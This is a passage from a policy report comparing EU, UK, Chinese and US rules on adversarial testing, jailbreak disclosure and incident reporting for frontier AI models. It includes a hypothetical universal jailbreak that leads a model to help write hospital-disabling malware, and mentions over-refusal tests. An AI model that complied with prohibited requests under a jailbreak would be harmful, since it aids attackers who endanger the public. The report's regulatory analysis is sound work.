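Article 55 of the EU AI Act applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer of such a model must carry out and document adversarial testing, reduce the risks it finds, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents "without undue delay". These duties began in August 2025, and the postponement of the high-risk rules doesn't affect them. Developers of models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply.

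A code of practice from July 2025 gives developers one way to show that they comply. Signatories promise safeguards that are sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure, and the code lists jailbreaking as an example. Before release, they give the Commission's AI Office a report explaining why the model's risks are acceptable. They must update the report if they later have reasonable grounds to think the explanation no longer holds. A newly discovered universal jailbreak could easily provide such grounds, so this is probably the closest any of the four jurisdictions comes to requiring developers to tell a regulator about a jailbreak that hasn't yet caused harm.

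Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which contains these promises, and Meta refused to sign. Meta is still subject to Article 55 but has to demonstrate compliance in some other way.

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents and test a model itself. It can then ask the developer to fix a problem or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A developer that fails to comply can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Four months is too short to judge how strictly the Commission will use these powers. The Commission also has to decide what "sufficiently robust" means when testers have broken every system they have tried.

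### The United Kingdom

The AI Security Institute probably has more experience of jailbreaking leading models than any other government body, but it has no legal power over them, and companies give it access voluntarily. Davies said in late 2025 that the team had worked with most of the leading developers for two years, including OpenAI on GPT-5. Before Fable 5 launched, the Institute, the US government and private testers spent what Anthropic says were thousands of hours in total attacking the model's safeguards.

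This arrangement has led to repairs, such as OpenAI's 2025 fixes to its biology safeguards. Developers get skilled testers for free and can share sensitive details without worrying that an inspector will fine them. But a company can stop cooperating, or launch a model before the Institute has finished testing it.

Britain has no general AI law. In January 2025 the government published a voluntary code on the cybersecurity of AI, under which developers should test their systems and publish a way to report flaws. The Online Safety Act is binding and covers some chatbots, mainly those that search the web or let users share what they generate. Ofcom, which enforces the act, can fine companies and ask a court to block a service. Those powers are meant for tackling illegal content and protecting children, so they would be poorly suited to dealing with a jailbreak that helps someone write malicious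 software.

On 30 November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for an international agreement that humans must always keep control of AI, with independent checks and disclosure of risks and incidents. He indicated that these principles should come before a dedicated British bill, so the Institute's work is likely to stay voluntary for some time.

### China

China regulates what chatbots produce more directly than the other three do. Under rules in force since August 2023, a company must pass a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China before offering the public a generative AI service that could influence opinion. The agency had registered 302 services by the end of 2024.

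The assessment follows the *Basic Security Requirements for Generative AI Service*, a technical document from 2024 that became a national standard in November 2025. The standard is formally only recommended, but companies have good reason to follow it because regulators use it when deciding on registrations. It includes three tests of a model's answers.

| Test | Minimum sample | Passing score |
|---|---|---|
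| Questions about all the listed risks | 1,000 | At least 90% acceptable answers |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 | No more than 5% refused |

The third test stops a company from passing the second by refusing everything. No law in the other three jurisdictions limits overblocking. However, the 31 listed risks mainly cover political content, discrimination, commercial wrongdoing and violations of personal rights, so a high score shows little about whether a model would help with weapons.

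The 95% refusal rate is also a poor measure of resistance to jailbreaks, because a company can meet it by testing with plainly worded questions, which well-trained models refuse most reliably. A model like DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which refused FAR.AI's direct requests but not its jailbreaks, could get a perfect score on such a test.

China's rules are stronger on what happens after release. A provider that discovers illegal content must stop producing it, correct the problem (for instance, by retraining the model), and report it to the authorities. It must also act against users who use its service to break the law. The standard adds continuous monitoring and a new assessment after important updates. Regulators can suspend the service if a violation is serious or the provider refuses to correct it.

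### One jailbreak under four systems

Suppose that on 4 January 2027 a researcher privately tells a large American developer about a universal jailbreak that gets its newest model to comply with all prohibited cybersecurity requests. Nobody seems to have used it yet. The developer has signed the EU code and, for comparison, also offers the model in China, though American companies generally don't.

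In the United States, a developer whose model is jailbroken without causing harm has no clear legal duty to tell anyone, since such a jailbreak isn't a critical safety incident under California law and probably isn't one under New York's. The developer may have promised to notify federal officials, as Anthropic has. In Britain it could tell the AI Security Institute but doesn't have to. The EU code probably requires it to update its report to the AI Office within a reasonable time. In China it would have to report if it found that the model had produced illegal content. China's 48-hour rule for reporting software flaws might also apply, but it's uncertain whether a jailbreak counts as one.

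Now suppose that on 11 January the developer learns that a criminal used the jailbreak to write software that shut down several French hospitals. Three patients died, and the damage came to $40 million.

| Jurisdiction | Who must be told about the attack, and by when | Who can order a withdrawal |
|---|---|---|
| US federal government | Nobody, under the AI programmes | The Commerce Department, if export controls apply |
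| California | Nobody, because the harm is below the threshold | Nobody under SB 53; the attorney general can seek penalties |
| New York | Probably nobody, for the same reason | Nobody under the RAISE Act; the attorney general can seek penalties |
| European Union | The AI Office, by 21 January because of the deaths, or by 13 January if the disruption is serious and irreversible | The European Commission |
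| United Kingdom | Nobody, under any AI law | Nobody, under any AI law |
| China | The authorities, with no fixed number of hours in the generative AI rules | The Cyberspace Administration and other regulators, by suspending the service |

The EU dates come from the code of practice, which gives developers ten days to report an incident involving a death and two days to report serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The developer would then have to send an update at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. A developer that hadn't signed the code would still have to report without undue delay. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act might also require a warning within 24 hours, but it covers products, and a chatbot on the developer's servers may fall outside it.

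If the same jailbreak and the same mistakes by the developer had led to the deaths of 60 patients instead of three, California's 15-day deadline would apply and the report would be due by 26 January. New York would probably expect a report within 72 hours of the developer determining that the incident qualified.

None of the deadlines is for a working patch. The EU and China require developers to correct serious problems, but a developer would face a specific deadline only if a regulator ordered one. The US government's power to withdraw the model is the least certain, because lawyers dispute whether giving someone access to a chatbot counts as an export.

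### Proposals for stronger rules

Some of the largest companies now want binding rules. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (December 2026) calls for compulsory government testing of the most advanced models before release and government standards for safety and robustness. The paper proposes giving governments legal authority to respond in stages, from demanding information or better safeguards to limiting computing power. With such powers, officials could have ordered a change to Fable 5's classifiers in June without cutting off every user.

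Microsoft also separates three kinds of reporting that current laws tend to combine. Companies would have to report defined critical incidents, would work with governments to contain them, and could voluntarily share weaknesses and near misses under legal protection. An unused universal jailbreak belongs in the last group. Legal protection could persuade companies to report more, but they could still withhold their most embarrassing failures.

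Microsoft already lets CAISI test its models, so a rule requiring such tests would burden it less than it would burden a rival that refuses them. Anthropic also wants regulation that applies equally to all leading developers and follows a lasting, transparent process. Such regulation would benefit Anthropic because it has spent heavily on safeguards that some competitors lack.

OpenAI's April 2026 cybersecurity action plan focuses on getting defensive tools to trusted people throughout society. This usefully complements testing but does not replace a rule on how strong safeguards must be.

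FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* announced a more modest "Minimal Standard for Safeguards", consisting entirely of defences that developers already use. A company could hardly argue that such a standard is technically impossible, and it would put pressure on the developers whose models did worst in FAR.AI's tests. But a developer can have a defence that is weak, so a regulator would also need to set a threshold for how well the defences perform when tested, which it could raise as attacks improve.

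### Objections to mandatory testing

The most influential objection in Washington is that testing slows innovation. Trump postponed the June order for two weeks over this concern, according to Insurance Journal's *Trump Takes Hands-Off Approach to AI Cybersecurity in New Order* (2026), and then signed a version without compulsory tests. Some critics opposed even this version, and BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) reports their fear that a voluntary system will later become mandatory.

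A 30-day review before each release could considerably delay companies that update their models often. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June, 5.1 in September and 5.2 in November, so the reviews would have taken up three months in half a year. Much of that time could overlap with the company's own tests, and a regulator could exempt minor updates. But the regulator would need to define "minor" carefully, since Franco's results suggest that Fable 5.1 was more vulnerable to persuasion than Fable 5.

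A more technical objection is that passing a test may create false confidence. Suppose finding a universal jailbreak takes an average of T hours of expert work, with the same chance of success in every hour. The chance of finding one within t hours is then

1 − e^(−t/T).

If T is 200 hours and government testers spend 40, they have an 18% chance of finding a jailbreak. After release, 1,000 equally skilled attackers who spend five hours each would almost certainly find one. Real attackers vary in skill and often repeat each other's work, but they still have an advantage over the testers. This is a good reason not to treat a pass as permanent, and to continue testing after release with a duty to fix what testers find. Testing before release is still useful, because even a short test would catch a model that breaks in ten minutes.

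Mandatory testing also requires enough skilled testers, and most of them work for the companies or a handful of outside groups. If a government agency falls behind, it has to delay launches or approve models it hasn't properly examined. Microsoft proposes using qualified private testers for much of the work and reserving government testing for the most serious risks. The private testers would need protection from commercial pressure, particularly if the developer chooses and pays them.

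The administration was already in a dispute with Anthropic when it restricted the company's models in June, which critics can also cite as a reason not to give officials more power. The Commerce Department imposed those restrictions under export rules, not a testing law. A statute with published thresholds, a deadline for the government's decision and a right of appeal would leave less room for a political grudge than the powers officials already have.

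Testing rules are weakest against models that developers release for download. A country can require tests before a company releases a model there, but people can still download models from abroad. If only American developers faced strict tests, some attackers would switch to foreign models with weaker safeguards. The EU avoids part of this problem by applying its law to every developer that places a model on its market, wherever the developer is based.
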